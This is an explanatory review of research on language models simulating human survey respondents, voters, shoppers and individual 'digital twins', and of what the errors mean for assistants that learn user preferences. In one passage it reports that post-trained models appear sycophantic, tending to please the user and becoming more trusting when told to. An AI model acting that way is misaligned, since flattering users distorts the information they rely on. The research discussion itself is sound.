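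Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed the facts about a person, keeping the facts and wording the same. For example, a prompt might mention someone's age before or after their party. This alone could move the topline by 10 points or more.

People are sensitive to the order and wording of survey questions too, and a good simulator should reproduce these effects, which pollsters have studied for decades. But human respondents never see the order in which a researcher lists a person's age, race and party in a prompt, so sensitivity to that order cannot correspond to anything in human behavior. A shift of 10 points is also larger than many of the differences pollsters try to measure. If support for a policy appears to rise from 45% to 55% between two simulated polls, the rise may reflect a change in public opinion or only a change in the order of the prompt.

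The order of the answers can matter as well. In research from 2023 that Shor and colleagues review, language models tended to favor the option labeled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out this bias, the models' answers became close to random.

Running each simulation with many different orders and averaging the results would be a sensible precaution. It would also show how much the answers depend on the order, which a single run can't reveal. The extra runs are worthwhile for a reward learner, because without averaging it could infer different preferences for two users who have the same characteristics and give the same feedback. Averaging can't show that the result is correct, though, since the model may be wrong in every order.

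### Two forecasts of the 2026 elections

Elections let researchers test simulated voters on a result that nobody knows yet. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive Senate races. They created 1,000 simulated voters for each state and used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate how each would vote. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared both the forecasts and that day's polling averages with preliminary results.

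| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulation was only a little less accurate than the polls. The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Removing the average lean leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so a good deal of the polls' advantage came from leaning less toward Republicans overall. Polling errors also tend to be similar across states in the same year, so 14 races provide less evidence than 14 separate elections would.

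Most differences between groups of simulated voters were in the right direction but too small. The simulated group results had a correlation of 0.79 with those in CNN's Voter Poll. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Their choices are the hardest to guess from party and past behavior, and they are also the voters a campaign most wants to learn about.

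*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) tried a more elaborate method for the House elections. It gave simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, and led each one through the stages that psychologists think people go through when they answer a survey question. Compared with a version that used only demographic details, this moved the forecast toward the Democrats, in the direction of the polls. But it overshot, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7.

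Jonaitis and colleagues see this as part of a persistent left-wing bias in language models. Verasight's forecast was wrong in the other direction, so adjusting both forecasts for a supposed left-wing bias would have improved the first but made Verasight's worse.

### Where simulated surveys do better

Some of the most favorable results come from outside politics or from narrow sets of questions. Campaigns & Elections describes a 2025 study of public opinion in Chile in which simulated answers came very close to human ones on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied a lot between questions and groups.

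Market research is another promising use, because a company often wants to know only which of several products people would prefer. Maier and colleagues (2025), from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, tested this use in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. In each survey, people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product.

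When the team asked language models for a number directly, the spread of ratings was unrealistic. So they asked for a short written reaction instead, such as "I might try it if it isn't too expensive". A separate program converted this reaction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The more closely the reaction resembled a reference statement, the more probability the method gave to that rating. A lukewarm comment might get most of its probability on 3 and some on 2 and 4.

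With this method, the simulated results reached 90% of the reliability the human surveys would show if the company repeated them, and the distribution of ratings was much closer to the human one. People have written many reviews of toothpaste and soap, so the method may not work as well for other questions. Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs also stand to gain if simulated customers work.

The method gives some probability to every rating, so it could be useful in reward learning, where people often give feedback as ratings. But some of that probability comes from the scoring method itself, because sentences about buying the same product resemble each other even when they express opposite views. Getting the total number of 1s right is enough for a market survey, but reward learning also requires the 1s to come from the people who dislike the product.

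## Can they stand in for one particular person?

An assistant that learns what its user wants serves one person at a time, so it can't rely on errors cancelling out as they can in a poll. Suppose users rate an assistant's replies out of five stars. Half of the users rate generously, half rate strictly, and both kinds like half of the replies they get.

| | Gives five stars to a reply they like | Gives five stars to a reply they dislike | Chance that they liked a five-star reply |
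|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Strict rater | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 26% | 70% |

A simulator that predicted the average perfectly would lead the assistant to settle on 70% for everyone, which is a little too high for generous raters and much too low for strict ones. Knowing the user's age or political party won't help if every group contains both kinds of rater. The assistant needs a model of how this particular user rates things, and a digital twin is an attempt at one.

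### How researchers build and test a twin

The usual method is a persona prompt that contains a lot of information about one person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 1,052 American adults, each lasting about two hours. An AI interviewer followed a script about their life stories and views on social issues, and asked follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

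Other teams start from old survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses a German household survey that has run since 1984. Its twins draw on answers to 38 demographic questions and 728 others. Another 183 questions are held out, meaning the model has to predict the answers without being given them.

Holding out a question isn't always enough, because the person may have answered nearly the same question elsewhere. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of their survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This kind of inference is legitimate, and an assistant would have to make similar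 inferences from its user's passing remarks.

### What a score of 85% means

The first version of Park and colleagues' study, the first large test of digital twins, used GPT-4o. Twins built from interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This normalized score is the twin's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves. If people match their own earlier answers 80% of the time, a score of 85% means the twin matches them 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the time.

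The normalization is reasonable, but it makes weak methods look good. The November 2026 revision of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes several baselines that show this clearly. The last two columns below are calculated from its raw figures.

| Method | Same answer as the person | Normalized score | Progress from the most common answer (0%) to the person's own consistency (100%) |
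|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | below 0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

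Giving everyone the most common answer earns a normalized score of 75%. Demographic details add almost nothing. Interviews and survey answers each add a lot, but even together they leave a third of the gap open. The interviews also don't need to last two hours. When the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, predicted each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. They were as accurate as the best twins, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question. A twin needs no such data, so it can answer a question that nobody has been asked before, which an assistant would often need it to do.

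Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Twins of two thousand people

Park's interviews are private, so other researchers can't build twins from them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public alternative, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and much else. The participants later repeated 88 of the questions, which came from classic experiments on judgment and a study of what people would buy at different prices. The twins had to predict the answers to these 88 questions from the participants' other answers.

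The scoring gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is off by one point scores 0.83. This makes high scores easy to get. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a simulator that always answers 4 scores 0.71 on average.

Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' repeated answers and 59.2% for random guesses. Dividing the twins' score by the participants' own consistency gives a normalized score of about 88%, close to Park's, but random guessing would get 72% on the same scale. The twins' score was a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. A dozen other setups, including different models and prompts, gave similar results.

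The twins often erred by being better informed or more sensible than the people they were based on. In one question, a flu kills 10% of the people it affects, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number. A learner that relied on these twins would infer far too much from a person's refusal of the vaccine.

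### Nineteen new studies

The twins' model could have been trained on descriptions of most of the experiments in these tests. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) was a harder test by much of the same team. They returned to the Twin-2K-500 participants with 19 preregistered studies, some of them entirely new, and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part. *Science Advances* published the study in September 2026, and *Science News* covered it that month in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

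The twins, this time running on GPT-4.1, scored about 75% on the same measure of accuracy, while random guesses scored 63%. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20. Squaring this gives 0.04, so on a typical outcome, the twins' answers could account for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

Twins with all 500 answers were only slightly more accurate than twins with 14 demographic facts, but the extra detail did improve the correlation. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from all 500 answers might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people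 in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

For reward learning, ranking people correctly but getting their levels wrong is a serious limitation. A company could use the ranking to choose which customers to contact first, but an assistant has only one user and needs to know whether that user wants the thing at all.

The study describes five distortions:

- The twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
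- They lean on demographic stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were 0.13 away from those of the demographic twins on average, but 0.25 away from those of the real people.
- They represent some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They have views of their own. They trusted other people more than the participants did, and they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
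- They are too rational and know too much.

The comparison behind the second point is somewhat harsh. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again, their answers differed by about 0.18, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's. The fourth point is a particular concern for an assistant, which might wrongly assume that its user doesn't mind being tracked.

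The fifth distortion had an exception. Like people, the twins strongly favored the default option in a well-known experiment, but they didn't in a new one. This suggests they were reproducing a published result rather than a habit of the person each twin simulated.

Peng and colleagues also compared the twins with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. XGBoost needed about 180 participants' answers to a question before its predictions for everyone else correlated with the real answers as well as the twins' did. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29, while the best version of the twins reached 0.23. The low correlations are therefore not entirely due to the language model. The 500 answers may contain little information about how someone will react to a particular news story or job advertisement.

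### Why the results look so different

Park's 85% is a normalized accuracy and the mega-study's 0.20 is a correlation, so the two can't be compared directly. Dividing the mega-study's accuracy by the participants' consistency in Twin-2K-500 would give a normalized score of about 92%, which is higher than Park's. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so this doesn't mean that the mega-study's twins were better. But the mega-study's reputation for discouraging results comes largely from reporting a correlation and comparing the twins' accuracy with that of simpler methods.

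Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, who point out that the two teams calculated them differently. Park's team compared a person with their twin across many questions, while Peng's team compared many people with their twins on a single question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both kinds of correlation.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three foods from 1 to 5, and each has a twin that gives a typical person's ratings.

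| | Chocolate | Toast | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both twins | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Across the three foods, each twin's correlation with its person is 1.0. But the twins are identical, so they don't indicate who likes chocolate more, and the mega-study would count their correlation on that question as zero. Something similar happened with personality traits in Park's study. Twins built from demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants, yet their average error was the same as from guessing the sample average for everyone.

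Part of the difference is real, though. In the revised study, interviews and survey answers clearly made the twins more like the individuals. With both sources, a twin's answer matched its person's 73% of the time and matched that of a twin with no personal information 64% of the time. For demographic twins, the figures were 61% and 75%. In the mega-study, even the most detailed twins were closer to the twin with no information than to the person.

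The use of interviews probably doesn't explain this, because Park's twins did equally well with survey answers alone. A better model doesn't seem to be enough either, since Peng's team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. A more likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes on subjects such as religion and family, and a person's other attitudes are good evidence of these. The mega-study mostly asked for reactions to something new. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mega-study's twins did especially badly on political outcomes, and political attitudes are fairly stable.

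Park's own results on behavior fit this account. The participants played five economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic twins missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and twins with interviews and survey answers missed by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Adding the interviews and survey answers didn't help predict people's choices in these games.

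Reward learning relies more on preferences than on opinions. Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford quoted in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), explains why preferences are harder to predict. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad will probably distrust other technology, but liking war books implies little about whether a person likes mysteries.

A useful test for reward learning would therefore remove what people have in common before scoring the twin. Ana and Ben's average ratings are 4.5 for chocolate, 3 for toast and 1.5 for liver. Compared with these averages, Ana likes chocolate more and liver less, and Ben's preferences are the opposite. Both twins have Ana's pattern, so the correlation is now 1 between Ana and her twin and −1 between Ben and his. An assistant that used Ben's twin would expect Ben to like chocolate more than he does, and every correction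 from Ben would have to work against that expectation.

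## Why do the simulations go wrong, and does training on human data repair them?

Ana's and Ben's twins were identical because the model gave both a typical person's tastes. Similar errors appear in games, psychology experiments and polls, so they may have common causes. Researchers have proposed four: training that favors one good answer, training text that describes people more often than it records their behavior, persona prompts that lead the model to stereotype, and experimental conditions that change the simulated person along with the situation. Fixing one of these may not correct the errors caused by the others.

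### Training toward one good answer

Post-training shifts a base model's probabilities toward highly rated answers. In a common form, training ideally multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's rating. Suppose a base model splits 60/40 between accepting an offer and refusing it, and raters prefer acceptance enough that its factor is seven times that of refusal. The odds of acceptance rise from 1.5 to 10.5, and the split becomes 91/9.

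*SimBench* tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which include surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. It compares each model's error with that of an even spread over the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even spread's distance from people)

The distance is the total variation distance. If people split 80/20, an even spread is off by 0.30. A model that predicts 95/5 is off by 0.15, so it scores 50. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with size. But each doubling in size added about the same number of points, so each further gain requires a larger increase in size than the last. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

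Among the larger models, the post-trained versions scored higher than the base versions.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 19.8 |

This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that base models predict people slightly better. The results differ partly because *SimBench* read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. Its table therefore compares emulation with estimation as well as two stages of training.

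The other reason is that post-training helps only where people mostly agree. The team measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. The gain from post-training was as high as 40 points where entropy was low, and its correlation with entropy was −0.94. Post-training broke even at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a two-option question is a split of about 76/24.

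In a further analysis, post-training added about 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, but subtracted about 1.7 points by narrowing the spread of their answers.

This pattern is awkward for reward learning because post-training helps most on the questions that reveal least about what an individual wants. A learner gets little information from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. The entropy of the answers limits how much an answer can reveal about the person who gave it. The limit is 0.29 bits for a 95/5 split and 0.97 bits for a 60/40 split, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

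Post-training may also make simulated people too agreeable. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people. Telling it that it needed to trust the other player made it more trusting still, but the same instruction did not work on people. They suspect sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever is using the model, although none of the studies they reviewed discussed it explicitly. If a simulator predicts that satisfied users always give five stars, a reward learner that relies on it will mistake a satisfied user's four-star rating for a complaint.

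### Text about people and prompts about groups

Anthis and colleagues also blame the training text, because what people say online differs from what they do. The *SimBench* results fit this explanation. Models were best at predicting stated opinions and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas.

Even the best models often predicted answers less accurately than an even split across the options would have on questions about manipulating others, believing conspiracy theories or finding jokes funny. *SimBench* attributes this to alignment training, which discourages models from expressing unpleasant views. The datasets differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the error comes from the initial training text and how much from later training.

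Persona prompts add their own errors because every detail has associations. Researchers sometimes use a name to suggest a person's ethnicity without stating it. But Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that Americans associate names common among African Americans with lower social status and a criminal record, so a model may make the same associations.

Removing every stereotype would not make a simulator accurate, though. About 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so a simulation in which half of them were women would be wrong. About 60% of American pharmacists are women, so a simulation in which most were men would also be wrong. Anthis and colleagues therefore want researchers to say whether a bias makes a simulation more or less accurate.

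In *SimBench*, five leading models did worse when predicting a particular group's answers than when predicting the general population's. Their scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. The test used the questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

Users may also adapt to an assistant that relies on stereotypes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people might mention a demographic detail because they expect the stereotype to get them the answer they want. A reward learner that treated such details only as descriptions of the user would miss that the user included them to influence the answer.

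### When the price changes the shopper

Some errors arise even if the model has learned human behavior correctly. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows how this happens when a researcher changes one thing in a prompt and expects everything else to stay the same.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would buy a bottle of juice at $2 and at $4. Half of the shoppers are in a discount store and half in an expensive one. In an experiment with real people, the researcher sets the price at random, so the mix of shoppers is the same at both prices. A language model simulating the shoppers is given only the price. In ordinary life, a $4 bottle is more likely to be in an expensive store, so the model infers the store from the price. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the discount store at $2 and to the expensive store at $4.

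| | Buy at $2 | Buy at $4 | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers in the discount store | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Shoppers in the expensive store | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Experiment, with half in each store | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Simulator that guesses the store from the price | 63% | 56% | 7 points |

The simulator knows exactly how each kind of shopper behaves, but it still underestimates the effect of the price by a factor of five. This is confounding: something other than the price differs between the two conditions and also affects sales. In symbols, the experiment measures

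Σ P(buy | price, store) × P(store),

while the simulator calculates

Σ P(buy | price, store) × P(store | price).

Gui and Toubia found this pattern with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised the current price in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiration date. They then asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the products. Fewer people said they would buy as prices rose, whereas simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

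Specifying the missing details can help, but it can also introduce new errors. Adding demographic information helped somewhat. But when a fixed price was stated for a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price, and mentioning it had made it far too important in the simulation. When Gui and Toubia added traits to the persona one at a time, the error fell at first and then rose again.

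Telling the model about the experiment worked better. The new prompt said that the price was random, gave its range and said that the customer didn't know this. It reduced the error for every model tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But it also asked the model to predict customers' behavior as an expert instead of answering as a customer. Some of the improvement may come from that change, since post-trained models tend to be better at estimating what people do than at emulating them.

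*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to conversations. Suppose a developer tests two health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language, so the model may start to write the man as a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may write him as someone less active. If he is happier with the second coach, this may be because the less active man is easier to please, not because the coaching is better.

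The team tests a simulation by asking the simulated users about something the experiment could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between conditions by more than chance, the model has simulated different people in each condition. Models from several major families failed this test. Adding traits relevant to the experiment reduced the problem, while less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

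Confounding would affect an observation model, which has to hold the preference fixed while the situation changes. Suppose thrifty shoppers buy a $4 bottle 20% of the time and other shoppers buy it 60% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, a purchase should raise the probability that the shopper isn't thrifty from 50% to 75%. But if the high price makes the model simulate a special occasion, so that its simulated thrifty shoppers buy 50% of the time, the probability will rise only to 55%.

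### Centaur

If models learn too much from descriptions of people, training them on records of behavior should help. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The training text described each session, but only the participants' responses counted toward the model's score, so the model learned to predict those responses rather than the instructions.

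The team tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. Its average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving a low probability to the choice a person made, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialized models. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them.

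Three further tests moved gradually away from the training data.

| New feature | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Lower scores are better. Centaur improved on Llama each time, but it still predicted logical reasoning poorly, assigning a typical probability of 19% to a person's actual answer.

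Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. In all of these tests, it was given the participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why this can be misleading. A person might choose between two slot machines 100 times and switch only once, after the second machine becomes the better one halfway through. A rule that always predicts the previous choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but if it had to play the game itself, it would never switch.

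In a game like this run by Namazova's team, Centaur adapted to the change less well than ordinary Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data came from a simple model of learning, not from people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur failed to reproduce this, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do in that game. The two teams summarized its behavior differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people.

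Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialized models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people better than the specialized models on all four tasks they tried. They conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the participant in the transcript was already ignoring the order, and a good predictor should predict more of the same. Centaur also predicted better with the original instructions,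 so it used them to some extent.

The rewording test by Schröder and colleagues is harder to dismiss. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models, including Centaur, mostly rated the two as equally moral. A reward learner needs this sensitivity to wording, because a small change in a request can reverse what the person wants.

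Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it models behavior without cognition, and notes that its creators had toned down their claim to a unified model by the time they published. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks basic human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found in tests that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The difference in memory matters even for an observation model that isn't meant to explain the mind, because the model still has to predict when people forget things.

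Centaur's creators did not respond when a reporter asked about Liu and Ding's findings, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. The nearest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026), by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, including Eric Schulz, the senior author of the *Nature* paper. Younes Strittmatter had worked on Namazova's critique. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still help researchers find theories that apply to people.

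Their system began with two simple theories of how people choose between products that have several ratings. AI agents designed experiments for which the theories made different predictions, Centaur answered in place of human participants, and the agents rewrote whichever theory fitted worse. After 25 rounds, the team tested the two final theories on ten human experiments. Their predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the starting theories. Theories found by running the same process with people were off by about 13 points, but that process had used the same ten experiments to develop them.

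Jagadish and colleagues explain that choosing between theories requires less accuracy from a simulator than estimating behavior does, because the simulator only has to be right about whatever distinguishes the theories. The task also suited Centaur because it resembled one in the training data. Each choice was independent of the ones before, so the weakness Namazova's team had found couldn't affect the result. An observation model has to estimate probabilities, so this success doesn't show that Centaur could serve as one. Centaur could still help to find one, since each theory is a short program that people can read and check.

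*SimBench* independently tested how well Centaur's training generalizes to surveys and other questions. Centaur scored 8.5, better than the base version of Llama but only about half the 16.6 scored by Llama's ordinary post-trained version. Centaur preserved more of the spread in answers to questions that divide people, while the post-trained version did better on questions where people agree. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which also uses Psych-101, warns that nobody has tested whether such models work in conditions that produce more extreme behavior than the training data contains.

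### Training on social science and on users

Kolluri and colleagues used data closer to the surveys and scenarios that researchers most often simulate. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. They trained several models on it and tested them on studies left out of the training data. The best model, based on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the original model and 15% better than GPT-4o. Training also reduced a measure of bias between demographic groups by 10.6%.

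The 36% is a relative gain, so the predictions may still have been far from people's answers. The gain was 71% when the training data included other conditions from the same study. Data from the same setting is therefore much more useful than even a large amount of data from elsewhere. A company that wanted to simulate feedback on its assistant would probably need to collect some real feedback from its own users.

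Gui and Toubia found that training prompts should also explain where the data came from. They trained GPT-4o-mini on their shopping survey and tested it on product groups it had not seen, such as drinks or pet supplies. This reduced the average error in purchase rates from 53 percentage points to 13, or to 11 if the prompts explained that the prices were random. When they added records of Amazon purchases, which never show a shopper deciding not to buy, the error rose to 23 points without the explanation but only to 12 with it.

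Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that a model trained to copy comments may learn a user's favorite emojis but miss the point of what the user writes. Their model first describes the user's state (belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style), then writes the response. During training, a second language model compares both the description and the response with what the user actually wrote, and rewards a close match.

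The team tested the method on news comments, book reviews, emails and other writing by 26,000 users. HumanLM's average score was 13.2, while the untrained model scored 9.5 and a model trained to copy the users' wording scored 6.5. HumanLM beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, but all the scores are low on what appears to be a 100-point scale. In a live test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with simulated replies. About 56% rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, against 45% for the best alternative.

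For most datasets, the test topics came later than the training topics, so the model had to predict responses to new material. But the posts were of the same kinds and from the same sites, and the model often had a profile built from the user's earlier comments, so the results don't show how it would do in a different setting.

HumanLM's structure resembles what reward learning needs, because it goes from a person's goals and values to their words. However, the users never stated their goals and values. The second model judged whether each state was consistent with the comment, and several states can fit the same comment. Someone who praises a friend's terrible novel might like it, or might value the friendship more than honesty, and this kind of training rewards both explanations.

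### Are the problems tractable?

Anthis and colleagues group the problems into five types: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, nonhuman mechanisms and poor generalization to new situations. They argue that all five are tractable, because most studies have used only a few of the methods that could improve accuracy and the underlying models keep getting better. Researchers could use longer and more varied descriptions of people, ask models for whole distributions, have them predict as experts instead of playing a role, and train them on social science data. For now, they recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm.

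In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed simulations in several fields and attributed the failures both to limits inherent in language models and to poor study design. If they are right, better prompts will solve only part of the problem.

The evidence supports Anthis and colleagues on some of the five problems more than others. Simulated answers become more realistic when models are asked to state a distribution of responses or are trained on human responses, and explaining the experiment reduces confounding. But the repairs can conflict. Adding personal details can reduce confounding but also make those details affect the answers too much. Ordinary post-training and Centaur's training each bring improvements that the other doesn't, and nobody has yet shown that one model can combine them.

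The case is weakest for nonhuman mechanisms and generalization. The proposals here are to simulate people's underlying traits, keep testing, and look again as models and the tools for inspecting them improve. HumanLM is an early attempt to simulate those traits, but its low scores leave the question open. Generalization is especially important for reward learning because an assistant that acts on what it has inferred changes the choices its user faces next. The more it does for the user, the less those choices will resemble those in the experiments its simulator was trained on.

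## How can simulated answers be corrected with human ones?

Better prompts and training reduce a simulator's errors, but researchers also need to know how much error is left to get a reliable estimate. They can test the simulator against people once and then rely on it in similar studies. Alternatively, they can collect some human answers in every study, use them to measure the simulator's error in that study, and subtract it.

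### Checking once or checking every time

A researcher who follows the first policy might show that a model reproduces people's behavior in several trust games, then use the model alone to study trust in other situations. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They consider it useful for exploratory research, such as choosing which of many designs to test on people, because the human study can reveal the simulator's mistakes. They argue that it can't support confirmatory research, where the simulated result would be the evidence for a claim about people.

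They argue that simulated answers could simply replace human ones only if two conditions held. The model's training data must not include the kinds of scenarios the researcher wants to study, and the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. Suppose a simulator overestimates Democrats' donations by $1 and underestimates Republicans' by $1. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $2.

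Simulated answers can produce a wrong estimate even when most of them are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which predicted labels were right 90% of the time, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. A researcher could rule out such errors only by knowing the human answers, which would make the simulator unnecessary.

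A single check can be enough if the researcher lists every scenario of interest in advance, such as all combinations of players and stakes in a game, and tests a random sample of them on people. The simulator's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios that aren't on the list.

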